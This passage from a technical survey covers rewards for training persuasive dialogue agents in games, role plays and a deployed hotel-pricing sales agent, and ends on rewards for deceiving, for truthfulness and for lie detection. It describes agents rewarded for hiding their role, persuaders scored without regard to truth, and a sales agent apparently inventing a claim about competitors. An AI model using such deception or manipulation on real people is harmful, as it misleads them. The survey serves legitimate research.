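These gains are large, but it's unclear how much the rewards for reading and influence contributed. The results aren't comparable with those of the outcome-only runs, which trained a single player rather than a whole side. Zhang and colleagues mention that rewarding wins was unstable in preliminary runs of this kind, but they report no matched outcome-only result for the full games. The win rate is also not fully independent of the reward, because R_aux rewards eliminating opponents, which is how the villagers win at Werewolf.

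The influence score has a similar problem. When one model plays all the villagers, most of the players it influences are copies of itself. A high score may mean that the copies have learned to coordinate, not that they can persuade anybody else. The Among Us crewmates developed private conventions in the same situation, until a frozen crewmate made them less useful.

The combined reward also doesn't show which message mattered, because the program averages the scores for beliefs and influence over a whole game. But the reward does let GRPO learn from a group of games even when the villagers lost every one.

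The trained villagers in nine-player Werewolf still won most games against other opponents. Over 100 games each, they won 96% against wolves played by Qwen3-4B, 94% against Qwen3.7-Max and 72% against Kimi-K2.5, the strongest of the nine opponents. So they probably hadn't just learned the quirks of one opponent. The wolves weren't learning, though, so the result doesn't show how the villagers would do against wolves that could adapt.

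Blinded raters preferred the trained model too. Its overall rating was 2.52 on a five-point scale, against 1.43 for the untrained model. Its rating for human-like play rose less, and that rise was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as invited people, but they repeated the analysis without games against Qwen3.7-Plus because it overlapped with "the scalable evaluator", which suggests that a model did some of the rating.

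### Rewarding an intended reply

A reply comes sooner than a vote. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) rewards a message for making the next player more likely to give the reply the speaker wants. The name comes from an economic model in which a leader moves first, anticipating how a follower will respond.

Their system has three parts. A large commercial model decides what the speaker wants, writing three replies it would like from the next player and three it would not, and drafts a plain message. A smaller model, the Refiner, rewrites the draft to be more persuasive. A third model, the Measurer, stands in for the next player and scores each rewrite:

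$$R(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \log P_F(\hat u_k^{+} \mid u) \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{3} \log P_F(\hat u_k^{-} \mid u)$$

Here u is the rewritten message, û⁺ and û⁻ are the wanted and unwanted replies, and P_F is the probability the Measurer assigns to a reply, given the game so far and the next player's hidden role. For each draft, the Refiner produces eight rewrites, and GRPO reinforces those that score above the group's average. Because each message gets its score immediately, training needs only recorded games. During play, the Refiner's input excludes the target replies and the next player's role.

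The logarithm rewards relative changes. Making a wanted reply ten times as likely earns 2.3, whether its probability rises from 1% to 10% or from one in a million to one in 100,000. Exact sentences are always improbable, so a reward based on raw probability would barely change when the wanted reply became more likely. But the logarithmic reward can rise a lot while the wanted reply remains very unlikely.

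Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested the Refiner in Werewolf, Avalon and One Night Ultimate Werewolf, adding it to two existing agents in each game. In 500 matches per game with randomly mixed players, it raised the overall win rate of all six agents by 2.0 to 7.7 percentage points. The best Werewolf agent's win rate, for example, rose from 38.6% to 44.7%.

The effect was larger when a whole team used the Refiner. In Werewolf, teams with the Refiner won 52% of their matches as villagers and 88% as werewolves, against 18% and 80% for teams without it. Asking a model to make the draft more persuasive helped much less. Averaged over both sides, this raised the win rate from 49% with the plain draft to 53%, compared with about 70% with the trained Refiner.

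Most of the gain came from making wanted replies more likely. A Refiner that learned only to do this averaged 64% in Werewolf, while one that learned only to make unwanted replies less likely did no better than the plain draft. This may be because the unwanted replies were already unlikely, and a player who avoids one objection can still raise another.

The Measurer's probabilities only predict how the real next player will respond. To check them, Zhang, Ye and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the actual replies in Werewolf were to the wanted ones. The average similarity rose from 0.53 before training to 0.73 after, so the Refiner did affect players other than the model that had scored it. It also worked with GPT-5, which had supplied none of the training games, although one Werewolf agent gained nothing from it when playing as a werewolf.

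The results with people are less conclusive. Sixteen volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six agents. Adding the Refiner to the strongest agent raised its win rate from 41.3% to 44.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few games. The agent also received fewer votes from human players, 0.39 per game instead of 0.54. Messages became longer during training, as they did in some of the vote-steering runs.

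The belief reward of Sarkar and colleagues favours movement towards the true culprit, but this reward does not. The Measurer receives the next player's hidden role during training, but the commercial model chooses the wanted replies using only what the speaker knows. If Red wrongly suspects Green, the wanted reply is an accusation of Green, and a persuasive message earns a high reward even though it moves the discussion in the wrong direction. The reward also covers only the next speaker. If Purple speaks after Red, the reward measures how Red's message affects the player least likely to concede anything, but not how it affects Green and Yellow, whose votes decide the game. Zhang, Ye and colleagues argue that influence spreads from each reply to the next. That is plausible in a discussion where players build on one another's claims, but the method assumes it rather than measuring it.

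## Turn-by-turn rewards in persuasive dialogue and their weight against the outcome

In a sales call or a medical consultation, the speaker often has five or ten turns to persuade a single listener, who says yes or no at the end. Rewarding progress before then requires a score after every turn. Researchers have tried asking the listener how far it agrees, asking an outside judge which messages helped, and reading off the probabilities with which the listener would answer a hidden question. They also have to decide how much the score should count relative to the outcome. In the most detailed experiment so far, a moderate weight helped a lot, but doubling it cancelled the benefit.

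### Asking the listener how far it agrees

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained small language models to argue for controversial claims from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. After each exchange the training program asks the listener, which is also a language model, to pick one of five attitudes from "disagree" (0) to "agree" (4). Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so the program asks about both and combines the answers:

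$$S = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s(Q) - s(\neg Q)}{8}$$

Here Q is the claim, ¬Q is its opposite and s is the attitude chosen. A listener who partly disagrees with the claim (1) and partly agrees with its opposite (3) scores 0.25. One who agrees with both scores 0.5, the same as a neutral listener.

The reward for a turn depends on where the listener started:

$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}}{1 - S_{\text{old}}} & \text{if agreement rises or stays the same} \\[2ex] \dfrac{S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{old}}} & \text{if agreement falls} \end{cases}$$

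The reward is the fraction of the remaining distance to 1 that a rise covers, so a rise from 0.25 to 0.50 earns 0.33, while an equal rise from 0.75 to 1 earns 1. Han and colleagues chose this formula because they think a listener who already mostly agrees is harder to move further.

The formula can reward a persuader for losing ground and then regaining it. A fall from 1 to 0.75 reduces the reward by only 0.25, but regaining that ground adds 1, for a net gain of 0.75. Such loops produce a net gain above the midpoint and a net loss below it. This does no harm in ToMAP, because each message is trained only on its own reward, so the persuader gains nothing by giving up ground now to win it back later. If a designer added up the same rewards over a whole conversation, the persuader could gain by repeating the loop, as the bicycle did by circling.

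Han and colleagues measured how far the listener's score moved over three turns per side, averaged over three listener models and three collections of claims. Training on the reward increased this shift unevenly, from 11.8 to 14.6 percentage points for one persuader with 3 billion parameters and from 12.4 to 21.8 for another. The full ToMAP system also gives the persuader a list of likely objections and a prediction of how strongly the listener holds each one, which raised the shifts to 17.5 and 24.4 points.

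But the first persuader got worse against Phi-4, a listener not used in training. Its average shift fell from 21.5 points before training to 16.2 after training on the reward alone. When Han and colleagues extended the conversations to ten turns, it also stopped gaining after the first three and finished only about one point ahead of the untrained model. The version with predicted objections kept gaining throughout. The first persuader may have stalled partly because each message was trained by itself, so it was not rewarded for saving an argument for later.

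The listener's stated attitude could also differ from the one its replies convey. To check this, human experts read 100 conversations and guessed the listener's final attitude from the text. In 78% of cases, they picked the attitude the model had reported, so the self-reports roughly match how the listener comes across. This check did not measure whether the same arguments would persuade a person.

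### Asking a judge which messages helped

An outside judge can score a conversation without questioning the listener. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, used role plays in which two agents have private goals, such as winning a negotiation. At the end, GPT-4o rates how far an agent reached its goal, on a scale up to 10. It then goes through the finished conversation and gives each of the agent's messages a credit between 0 and 1. The reward for the message at turn t is

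$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

where G is the final score and A_t is the credit. In a conversation that scores 9, a message with a credit of 0.5 earns 4.5. In a conversation that scores 2, even a message with full credit earns only 2.

Multiplying turn rewards by the outcome removes the need for a separate weight λ, but it undervalues good messages in failed conversations. If a lost game in the five-player example scored zero, Red's accurate report about the engine room would get no reward, as with the outcome reward alone.

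GPT-4o can assign these credits only after the conversation is over, but training requires a score as soon as the persuader writes a message. Yu and colleagues trained a smaller reward model to predict the final credits from the conversation up to that point. Reinforcement learning improved on imitation only when the labels were made with hindsight. On the 14 hardest scenarios, a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o's conversations scored 6.76 for reaching its goal. Reinforcement learning scored 6.69 with labels from a judge who saw only the preceding messages, and 7.81 with labels from a judge who saw the whole conversation.

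The results also depended on how the judge divided the credit. Giving every message the full final score produced 5.61, worse than imitation. Forcing the credits in a conversation to add up to 1 produced 6.74, and letting the judge credit each message independently produced 7.21. The rest of the gain, from 7.21 to 7.81, came from averaging the credit for the goal with credits for building the relationship and for learning about the other person.

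GPT-4o supplied the training labels and also scored the finished agents, so the agents may have learned partly what GPT-4o likes. Yu and colleagues argue against this. The improvement held up with five different evaluators and five different conversation partners, and human raters put the agents in the same order. The human scores support only part of that argument:

| Agent | GPT-4o's score | Human score |
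|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (Sotopia-π) | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Credit for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Credit for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human and GPT-4o ratings improved by nearly the same amount from the first row to the second. From the second to the third, GPT-4o's score rose by 0.60 and the human score by 0.09. Crediting individual messages for the goal therefore seems to have made the agents better at the task, while most of the gain from the other two credits appeared only in GPT-4o's ratings.

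### Reading the listener's probabilities

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes the score from the listener without making it state an opinion in the conversation. The paper's method, PROBE-RPO, trains a 4-billion-parameter persuader against a fixed 14-billion-parameter listener.

The conversations take place in a simulator called PersuArena, which gives the persuader a goal and the listener a hidden profile. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer must persuade the head of critical care to give up a sepsis protocol that he helped pioneer. She doesn't know that his unit had two complications under the protocol last year, or that he fears a change will reopen the internal review. Her strongest argument is administrative, but he resists any hint that the change is for administrative reasons.

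The listener can accept, accept on condition that one outside item is confirmed, reject, or leave the matter undecided. It announces a decision by ending its reply with a fixed marker. The program deletes any such marker that the persuader writes, so the persuader can't declare its own success.

After every reply, the program makes a copy of the conversation from the listener's side and adds a yes/no question. It does this for three questions:

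- Has the persuader understood what really worries me?
- Is the persuader persuasive, for example in the choice of strategy?
- Am I more open to the proposal than before?

For each question the program reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the listener's next word, then discards the copy. The questions never enter the real conversation, so they can't influence what either side says next. If p is the probability of each answer, the score for question k at turn t is

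$$s_{t,k} = p^{\text{yes}}_{t,k} - p^{\text{no}}_{t,k}$$

A listener who would say "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2 scores 0.6. The belief B_t is the average of the three scores, and the reward for the turn is half the change in it:

$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

Since B_t lies between −1 and 1, so does the reward. (*Belief* is a loose term here, because the questions ask about the persuader and the listener's own openness and not about a fact.)

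Reading the answers takes about as long as calling a judge of the same size after every turn, but it uses less memory because the listener is already loaded and the program doesn't need a second model for this step.

The signal is less gradual than the formula suggests. In 83% of readings the listener was almost certain, with a score above 0.95 or below −0.95. So most of the reward comes in a few jumps, when an answer flips from "no" to "yes", and many messages receive almost no reward on their own.

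### Combining belief with the decision

The final decision earns +3 for acceptance, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A judge model then reads the transcript and adds between −2 and +2 for strategy, such as asking about concerns before arguing and changing approach after pushback. This addition is large enough for a conditional acceptance with the best strategy score, which totals 3, to outscore a full acceptance with the worst, which totals 1.

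Training uses groups of four conversations from the same scenario. Every message at turn t of conversation i gets the advantage

$$A_{i,t} = A^{\text{out}}_i + \sum_{s=t}^{T_i} \left(\lambda\, r_{i,s} - \mu\right)$$

The first term is the usual GRPO advantage for the decision and the strategy score, and is the same for every message in the conversation. The second term sums the weighted belief rewards from turn t to the last turn, T_i, after subtracting from each one μ, the average weighted belief reward per turn in the group. A message therefore gets credit for belief changes that follow it but not for earlier ones.

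These belief rewards are potential-based but omit the deduction at the end of the dialogue, so the persuader gets a bonus for leaving the listener with a high belief, and the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. Restoring the deduction would leave the belief rewards with no learning signal, as it did with GRPO in the five-player game.

In one of the test conversations, a lab manager wants a principal investigator to preregister an experiment and repeat it internally before submitting an important paper. The investigator's hidden profile makes him resist any pressure, however good the argument. The last column below gives the advantage, calculated with λ = 0.5 and assuming that μ was 0.06.

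| Turn | Persuader's move | Belief reward | Belief part of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what is behind the concern | 0.000 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Presents the request as a matter of credibility, not bureaucracy | 0.010 | 0.26 |
| 3 | Offers a concrete 30-day plan | 0.716 | 0.32 |
| 4 | Hands the decision back to the investigator | 0.242 | 0.02 |
| 5 | Calls it a shared choice, and the investigator accepts | 0.032 | −0.04 |

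The belief rewards add up to 1, the maximum for a conversation, because the investigator went from a near-certain "no" on all three questions to a near-certain "yes". At turn 3, he became convinced that the lab manager understood his worries and that he himself was more open to the plan. He rated the lab manager as persuasive only at turn 4, when the decision was his to make.

The opening question received no reward of its own but still gets a positive advantage, because the later gains count towards it. The message that secured the acceptance gets a slightly negative belief advantage, since hardly any belief was left to gain, so only the outcome term can reinforce that message.

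Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, had the same conversation and raised the listener's belief to the maximum by turn 6. Over the next four turns the investigator kept promising to review the plan, and the conversation ended without a decision.

### Choosing the weight

Across the 120 test scenarios, Liu and colleagues found that the two kinds of reward worked better together than either did alone. The untrained persuader won full acceptance in 5.0% of scenarios. Training on the decision alone raised this to 24.2%, and adding the strategy score raised it to 35.8%. Training on belief alone produced full acceptance in 19.2% of scenarios and conditional acceptance in 37.5%, so the persuader had learned to make listeners receptive, but often without getting them to commit fully. With all three rewards and λ = 0.5, it won full acceptance in 52.5% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Claude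 Haiku 4.5, the best of the models without this training.

They then compared λ = 0, 0.5 and 1, keeping the decision reward and strategy score unchanged. The table lists every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) they tested. A listener counts as receptive if its belief ended above 0.5.

| Weight λ | Training step | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | Average final belief | Receptive listeners who fully accepted |
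|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 21.7% | 23.3% | 0.46 | 31.7% |
| 0 | 80 | 35.8% | 20.8% | 0.56 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 52.5% | 20.8% | 0.67 | 67.0% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 50.8% | 14.2% | 0.56 | 70.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 30.0% | 34.2% | 0.67 | 38.5% |
| 1 | 60 | 25.0% | 30.0% | 0.58 | 35.3% |
| 1 | 80 | 17.5% | 43.3% | 0.58 | 22.4% |

With no weight on the belief rewards (λ = 0), all four conversations in a group got the same outcome reward in 21% of groups, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from in those groups. These ties became more common as the persuader's results grew more alike, reaching about 35% late in training. At λ = 0.5, only 10.3% of groups tied on the outcome, and the belief rewards still differed between conversations in 83% of those.

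A designer can also reduce ties by grading the outcome on a scale instead of as a yes or no. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, rewarded a persuader only for the listener's final stance on a seven-point scale, relative to what the persuader could expect without sending a message. Even a model with 3 billion parameters became much more persuasive this way, without any score for individual turns. A designer with access to such a scale should try it first, though it doesn't identify which message helped and isn't available when the outcome is a signature or a sale.

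Too much weight caused the opposite problem. Listeners ended with the same average belief under the best checkpoints at λ = 1 and λ = 0.5, but they fully accepted in only 30.0% of scenarios at λ = 1, compared with 52.5% at λ = 0.5. The belief reward barely distinguishes full acceptance from conditional acceptance. At λ = 0.5, the weighted belief rewards averaged 0.479 in conversations that ended in full acceptance and 0.461 in those that ended in conditional acceptance. Nearly all the change in belief has already happened by the time a listener accepts conditionally, for example when a doctor says he will switch protocols after seeing one more document.

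Belief rewards affect training more than their size suggests. Even at λ = 1, the belief rewards of a whole conversation can't exceed 1, while full acceptance is worth 2 more than conditional acceptance. But PROBE-RPO divides the outcome term by its standard deviation within the group and doesn't do the same to the belief rewards. At λ = 1, the variation in belief rewards within a group was only 8.6% of the variation in outcome rewards, yet belief supplied 27.1% of the size of the advantage. At λ = 0.5, the figures were 4.9% and 15.6%. Belief's share of the advantage is therefore the number to record during training, because the advantage is used to update the model.

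Liu and colleagues also sorted 5,108 of the persuaders' messages by type and compared the rewards for each type with the outcomes of the dialogues. Messages that specified who would do what, and by when, were associated with a 16.4-point higher chance of full acceptance, the largest increase for any type, but they earned the lowest belief reward. Open questions about the listener's concerns earned the highest belief reward and had no clear relation to acceptance. Weighting the belief reward too heavily in training could therefore teach a persuader to keep asking sympathetic questions and never propose a plan.

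These are correlations, and timing may explain some of them. The trained persuader asked most of its questions at the start, when belief was near its minimum, and gave most of its plans in the middle turns, when less was left to gain. The lab manager gave the 30-day plan while the investigator was still unmoved, and that message earned a higher reward than any other in the conversation.

### Why training results favoured the wrong weight

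The run with λ = 1 looked best during training, where its acceptance rate peaked at 58.3%, against 52.1% for λ = 0.5. But on the test scenarios, its best checkpoint did worse than those of the other two runs. Between steps 60 and 80, its acceptance rate kept rising in training but fell from 25.0% to 17.5% on the test scenarios. Total reward would be an even worse way to compare the runs, because λ multiplies part of it, so totals from runs with different values of λ aren't on the same scale.

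The test allowed ten turns instead of the six in training, and 95% of its scenarios had high stakes, compared with 48%. Its listeners were more often colleagues or acquaintances and less often friends. The extra turns probably weren't the cause, since the other two runs did better in the test than in training. The persuader with λ = 1 may have learned habits that worked on friends when little was at stake, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

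Liu and colleagues compared all seven checkpoints on the same 120 scenarios they used for their main result. Picking the best checkpoint this way tends to overestimate its performance, so the true acceptance rate at λ = 0.5 may be somewhat below 52.5%. It is safer to choose λ on separate scenarios, using the outcome alone, and to keep the test scenarios for one final measurement.

Each weight also had only one training run. The 95% interval around 52.5%, from about 44% to 61%, covers only the chance involved in testing on 120 scenarios, not variation between training runs. The outcome-only run improved by 14 points between steps 60 and 80, almost as much as the 16.7-point gap between it and the best run. It kept training well beyond step 80, but the comparison includes no later checkpoint, so we don't know how much of the gap would have remained.

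Giving belief some weight is still fairly well supported, because both checkpoints at λ = 0.5 beat all five others by at least 15 points and the tied groups are a clear reason why it would help. There is only weak support for 0.5 in particular. The best value could be 0.3 or 0.7, and it would change if the designer set the reward for acceptance to +10 or measured belief on another scale.

The persuader also performed well with listeners it hadn't trained with. On 60 of the scenarios, it won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of cases and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%, more than any untrained persuader achieved with the same listeners. Liu and colleagues tested only simulated listeners, not people.

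The reward doesn't measure truth either, so the chief medical officer would receive the same reward for citing an invented clinical trial as for citing a real one, if the doctor believed it. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a hidden question about whether the listener feels pressured. This could penalise bullying, but it would miss lies that don't make the listener feel pressured.

Changing the weight also can't make up for a signal that contains little information. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, trained a charity fundraising agent with weights chosen from experience: 0.4 on the listener's agreement to donate, 0.4 on the donation and 0.2 on a penalty for the listener changing their mind. Small networks predicted all three quantities from the dialogue, but they explained only 1.5% of the variation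 in agreement, 15.5% in donations and 6.3% in changes of mind. The evaluation also used predicted rewards, so the reported improvements may partly reflect the predictors' errors. A designer should check how well a signal predicts the outcome in existing conversations before tuning its weight.

### Rule checks in a deployed sales agent

Companies that put a persuasive agent on the phone also need to control what it says. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, that phones hotel managers and tries to get them to lower their room prices. The researchers all work for Fliggy, so this is a company's account of its own product.

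Their training method, called REPO, starts from a reward model that has learned from people's preferences between pairs of replies. A language-model judge and a set of automatic rule checks then adjust its score:

$$R = R_{\text{model}}\left(1 \pm \frac{E}{n}\right)$$

E is the sum of the judge's score and the rule score, limited to the range from −n to n, where n is 100. The formula uses the plus sign when R_model is positive and the minus sign when R_model is negative, so a negative E always lowers the reward.

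Suppose the reward model gives a reply +2, but the judge deducts 30 because the agent treated the hotel's silence as consent. The reward drops to 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. If the reward model had given −2, the reward would drop to −2.6. Here n serves the same purpose as λ but works in the opposite direction, since a smaller n makes every deduction count for more.

This keeps the extra signals from overwhelming the main one, but it also limits the effect of each rule. Even the largest deduction only lowers a reply's score from +2 to 0, so a smooth reply that breaks a serious rule never scores below one the reward model rates as neutral.

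Most of the rule checks search the text for patterns such as mixed languages, repeated phrases or internal terms like "work-order". The judge handles violations that are harder to define, such as offering services outside the agent's job or accepting a price above the permitted limit. When the agent failed in a new way after deployment, Zeng and colleagues added a rule or changed the judge's instructions and continued training, which was quicker than collecting new preference data.

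A test on 9,653 real conversations compared the REPO agent with Fliggy's older dialogue system. Hotels responded after the agent's first sentence in 58.9% of calls, up from 46.7% with the older system, and 25.3% of price requests ended in agreement, up from 19.3%. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. But the older system wasn't a language model trained with a simpler reward, so the test can't separate the effect of REPO's reward from the effect of replacing the whole system. In the closest comparison of rewards, which was much smaller, three experts rated 30 conversations and gave the REPO agent an average of 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for the same model trained with GRPO.

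The agent's published instructions require honesty and list the target price and the current price as its only information. Yet in one reply that Zeng and colleagues present as better than the human-written script, the agent tells an e-sports hotel manager that several similar hotels nearby have already lowered their prices. The judge's published criteria and the listed rule checks cover tone, wording, format and price limits, but not whether such a claim is true.

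## Rewards for deceiving, for staying truthful and for spotting lies

Most of the rewards described so far do not depend on whether a message is true. A designer can take deception into account in three ways. The first is to reward the speaker for creating false beliefs, for instance to train a convincing impostor. The second is to penalize the speaker for creating them. The third is to leave the speaker's reward unchanged and reward the listener for detecting deception.

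### Lies, misleading truths and false beliefs

A *lie* is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. If Red glimpsed Purple in a dark corridor, mistook Purple for Green and said "I saw Green", the statement would be false but not a lie. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) points out that a definition that doesn't require this belief may also cover bullshit, where the speaker doesn't care whether the statement is true.

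A *misleading truth* is an accurate statement that leads the listener to a wrong conclusion, such as Red's report that Green had been in the engine room. A *false belief* is held by the listener, who may have had it before anyone spoke or formed it because of a lie, a misleading truth or an honest mistake.

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as intentionally leading someone to form or keep a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, to advance the deceiver's own goal. This covers lies and misleading truths, but not honest mistakes. Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional and whether silence can count.

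It's hard to tell what a language model believes or intends. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) therefore defines belief by behaviour. For example, the player Green believes that Red is the impostor if Green acts as though it had observed that Red is the impostor, and would have acted differently had it observed that Red is not. Checking the second condition requires rerunning the game with different information. The rewards below use simpler measures, none of which measures intention.

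### Paying an agent to hide its role

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, built a game called Rescue the General, in which soldiers can move and shoot but can't talk. Four blue players try to drag a general to the edge of the map, one red player tries to find and kill him, and one green player harvests trees. Only the red player can see which team the others are on.

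Red gets an extra reward for *Bayesian belief manipulation*, which means acting in a way that should make observers less sure of its true role. For an observer j, the program estimates

$$\rho_j = \frac{\pi_*(a \mid h)}{\sum_{z} \pi_z(a \mid h)\,P_j(z)}$$

Here a is red's action, π_z is the probability that a player with role z would take it, π_* is the same probability for red's true role, and P_j(z) is observer j's prior probability that red has role z. By Bayes' rule, seeing a multiplies j's belief in red's true role by ρ. Red receives −log ρ, which is positive when that belief falls.

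A blue player sees five others, one red, one green and three blue, so it starts with a probability of 0.2 that any particular one is red. Suppose red walks towards a tree, which a green player would do 80% of the time and a red or blue player 5% of the time. The denominator is 0.20 and ρ is 0.25, so blue's suspicion falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and red earns 1.39. Suppose instead that red steps towards the general, which a red player would do 60% of the time, a blue player 30% and a green player 10%. Blue's suspicion rises to about 0.38, and red loses 0.63.

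The h in the formula stands for what the observer thinks red has seen. Shooting towards the general gives red away if the observer knows that red can see the general, but otherwise the shot may look harmless. Red therefore has to estimate what others think it knows, and a separate network learns to do this during training.

The bonus equals the fall in the logarithm of the observer's belief. With a perfectly Bayesian observer and no discount, the bonuses over a game would add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first belief to the last, so red couldn't earn more by repeatedly revealing and hiding itself. But this is a potential-based reward without the deduction at the end of the game, so red keeps the bonus for a good disguise even if it loses.

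Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents with the bonus and four without. They set the bonus's weight to 0.5, which made it about a quarter of red's reward in early tests. By the end of training, blue players gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red had the bonus and 0.707 when it didn't. A blue player that ignored what it saw and only counted the roles would have scored 0.659, so watching a deceptive red apparently made blue's guesses worse. However, the 95% intervals for the results with and without the bonus overlap.

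Red became harder to identify but still lost most of its games. Its score improved from −8.71 to −7.21, where −10 is a loss and +10 a win. If no games ran out of time, it won about 14% of games instead of 6%. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against deceptive opponents but reached the same final score.

Red didn't learn to deceive without the bonus, but green learned to deceive even though it never received one. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to pose as green, which made blue hostile to green players and gave green a reason to hide its role.

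This reward measures beliefs, and nothing in a game without speech counts as a lie. In a conversation, the same formula would reward lies, misleading truths and well-timed silence alike. The reversed belief reward that Sarkar and colleagues gave to impostors does the same. Such rewards are mainly useful for creating difficult opponents to train listeners against.

### Charging a speaker for false beliefs

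Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, penalise a speaker for leaving the listener further from the truth. In their main example, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The house has five features that can be true or false, such as having a garage or being in a quiet neighbourhood. A language model reads the conversation and estimates what the buyer believes about each. The *belief misalignment* after n messages from the seller is

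$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\right)$$

where φ lists the true features, b₀ and b_n are the buyer's beliefs at the start and end, and the double bars add up the errors over all five features. If a buyer starts with two wrong beliefs and an honest seller corrects both in three messages, the score is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67. A score based on the size of belief changes in any direction would rate this seller as quite deceptive.

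The measure can also detect true statements that mislead. In another example, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the sales agent replies that it has a responsive panel and supports a fluid workflow. The agent says nothing clearly false, so a count of deceptive statements gives zero, but three of the customer's five beliefs are wrong by the end of the conversation.

Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the size of belief changes and 0.61 for a count of false statements. With only 60 conversations, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 could be due to chance.

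Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the seller. The table shows the main results, with both measures rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
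| KTO, task reward and deception penalty | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, deception penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced misalignment from 0.49 in the instruction-tuned model to 0.11, the 77.6% reduction that Abdulhai and colleagues report. Task reward fell by about a quarter, although they say performance did not suffer significantly. Training for honesty may not have caused this drop, because the model trained only for task reward lost just as much. Imitating filtered conversations lowered misalignment to 0.25 with almost no loss of task reward, so it makes sense to try that first.

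The figure of "77.6% less deception" is hard to interpret because it may depend on an arbitrary zero point. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the original scores for this task generally run from −1 to 0.5. If they mapped that range evenly onto 0 to 1, a conversation that left the buyer's errors unchanged would score 0.67, and every seller in the table would have left buyers better informed, on average, than at the start. The ranking of the sellers would stay the same.

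Telling a model to be honest was less reliable than training it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.68 on the house task with its default instructions and 0.75 when told to be truthful.

### What the penalty misses

Dividing by the number of messages weakens the penalty in long conversations. If a seller creates two false beliefs in four messages, the score is 0.5. After six more messages of small talk, it falls to 0.2, although the buyer is just as misinformed. A designer can avoid this by leaving out the division, so that the penalty is the listener's errors at the end minus those at the start.

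Subtracting the initial errors means a seller isn't penalized for leaving a false belief in place. If the buyer already wrongly thinks the house is big and the seller carefully avoids the subject, the score doesn't change. This can be deception under the definition used by Saad and colleagues, which includes leading somebody to *keep* a false belief.

One of the published examples shows this problem, along with noise in the belief readings. A charity worker tells a donor about a planned kitchen in Kenya and never mentions the charity's weaknesses. The misalignment score is 0.25, which Abdulhai and colleagues attribute to omissions, such as letting the donor think that the charity has already helped 100 children. But the listed beliefs show that the donor thought this before the charity worker said anything, so this error adds nothing to the score. The score comes from two beliefs that had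 changed by the last reading. One was the donor's belief in the kitchen, which the reading showed as lost even though the charity worker had described the kitchen throughout the conversation.

The penalty also depends on which statements the designer lists. Suppose the only one in the five-player game is "Purple is the impostor", which is true, and Red falsely claims to have seen Purple in the engine room. Blue's belief that Purple is the impostor rises from 0.25 to 0.70, so Blue's error falls by 0.45 and Red is rewarded for honesty. With this list, the penalty is the same as the Among Us speaking reward, apart from the scale. Now suppose the designer adds the false statement "Red saw Purple in the engine room". If Blue's belief in it rises from 0.05 to 0.80, Blue's total error rises by 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30, and Red is penalized for the lie. To include such statements, the designer needs the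 game's record of who saw what.

Even with a complete list, the penalty measures only the listener's false beliefs, so it applies to an honest speaker who is misunderstood but not to a liar whom nobody believes.

### Spotting offers that are too good to be true

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so any of them can break a promise. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a lie detector for the game called CTRL-D. CTRL-D uses part of CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy at a human level, to estimate how good a set of moves is for each player.

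Suppose Austria asks Italy to support an attack and promises something in return. CTRL-D extracts the proposed moves from the message and calculates three differences:

- **Bait** is how much Italy would gain by accepting instead of following its own plan, if Austria kept its promise.
- **Switch** is how much worse off Italy would be if it accepted and Austria broke the promise.
- **Edge** is how much Austria would gain from Italy's cooperation while following its own plan.

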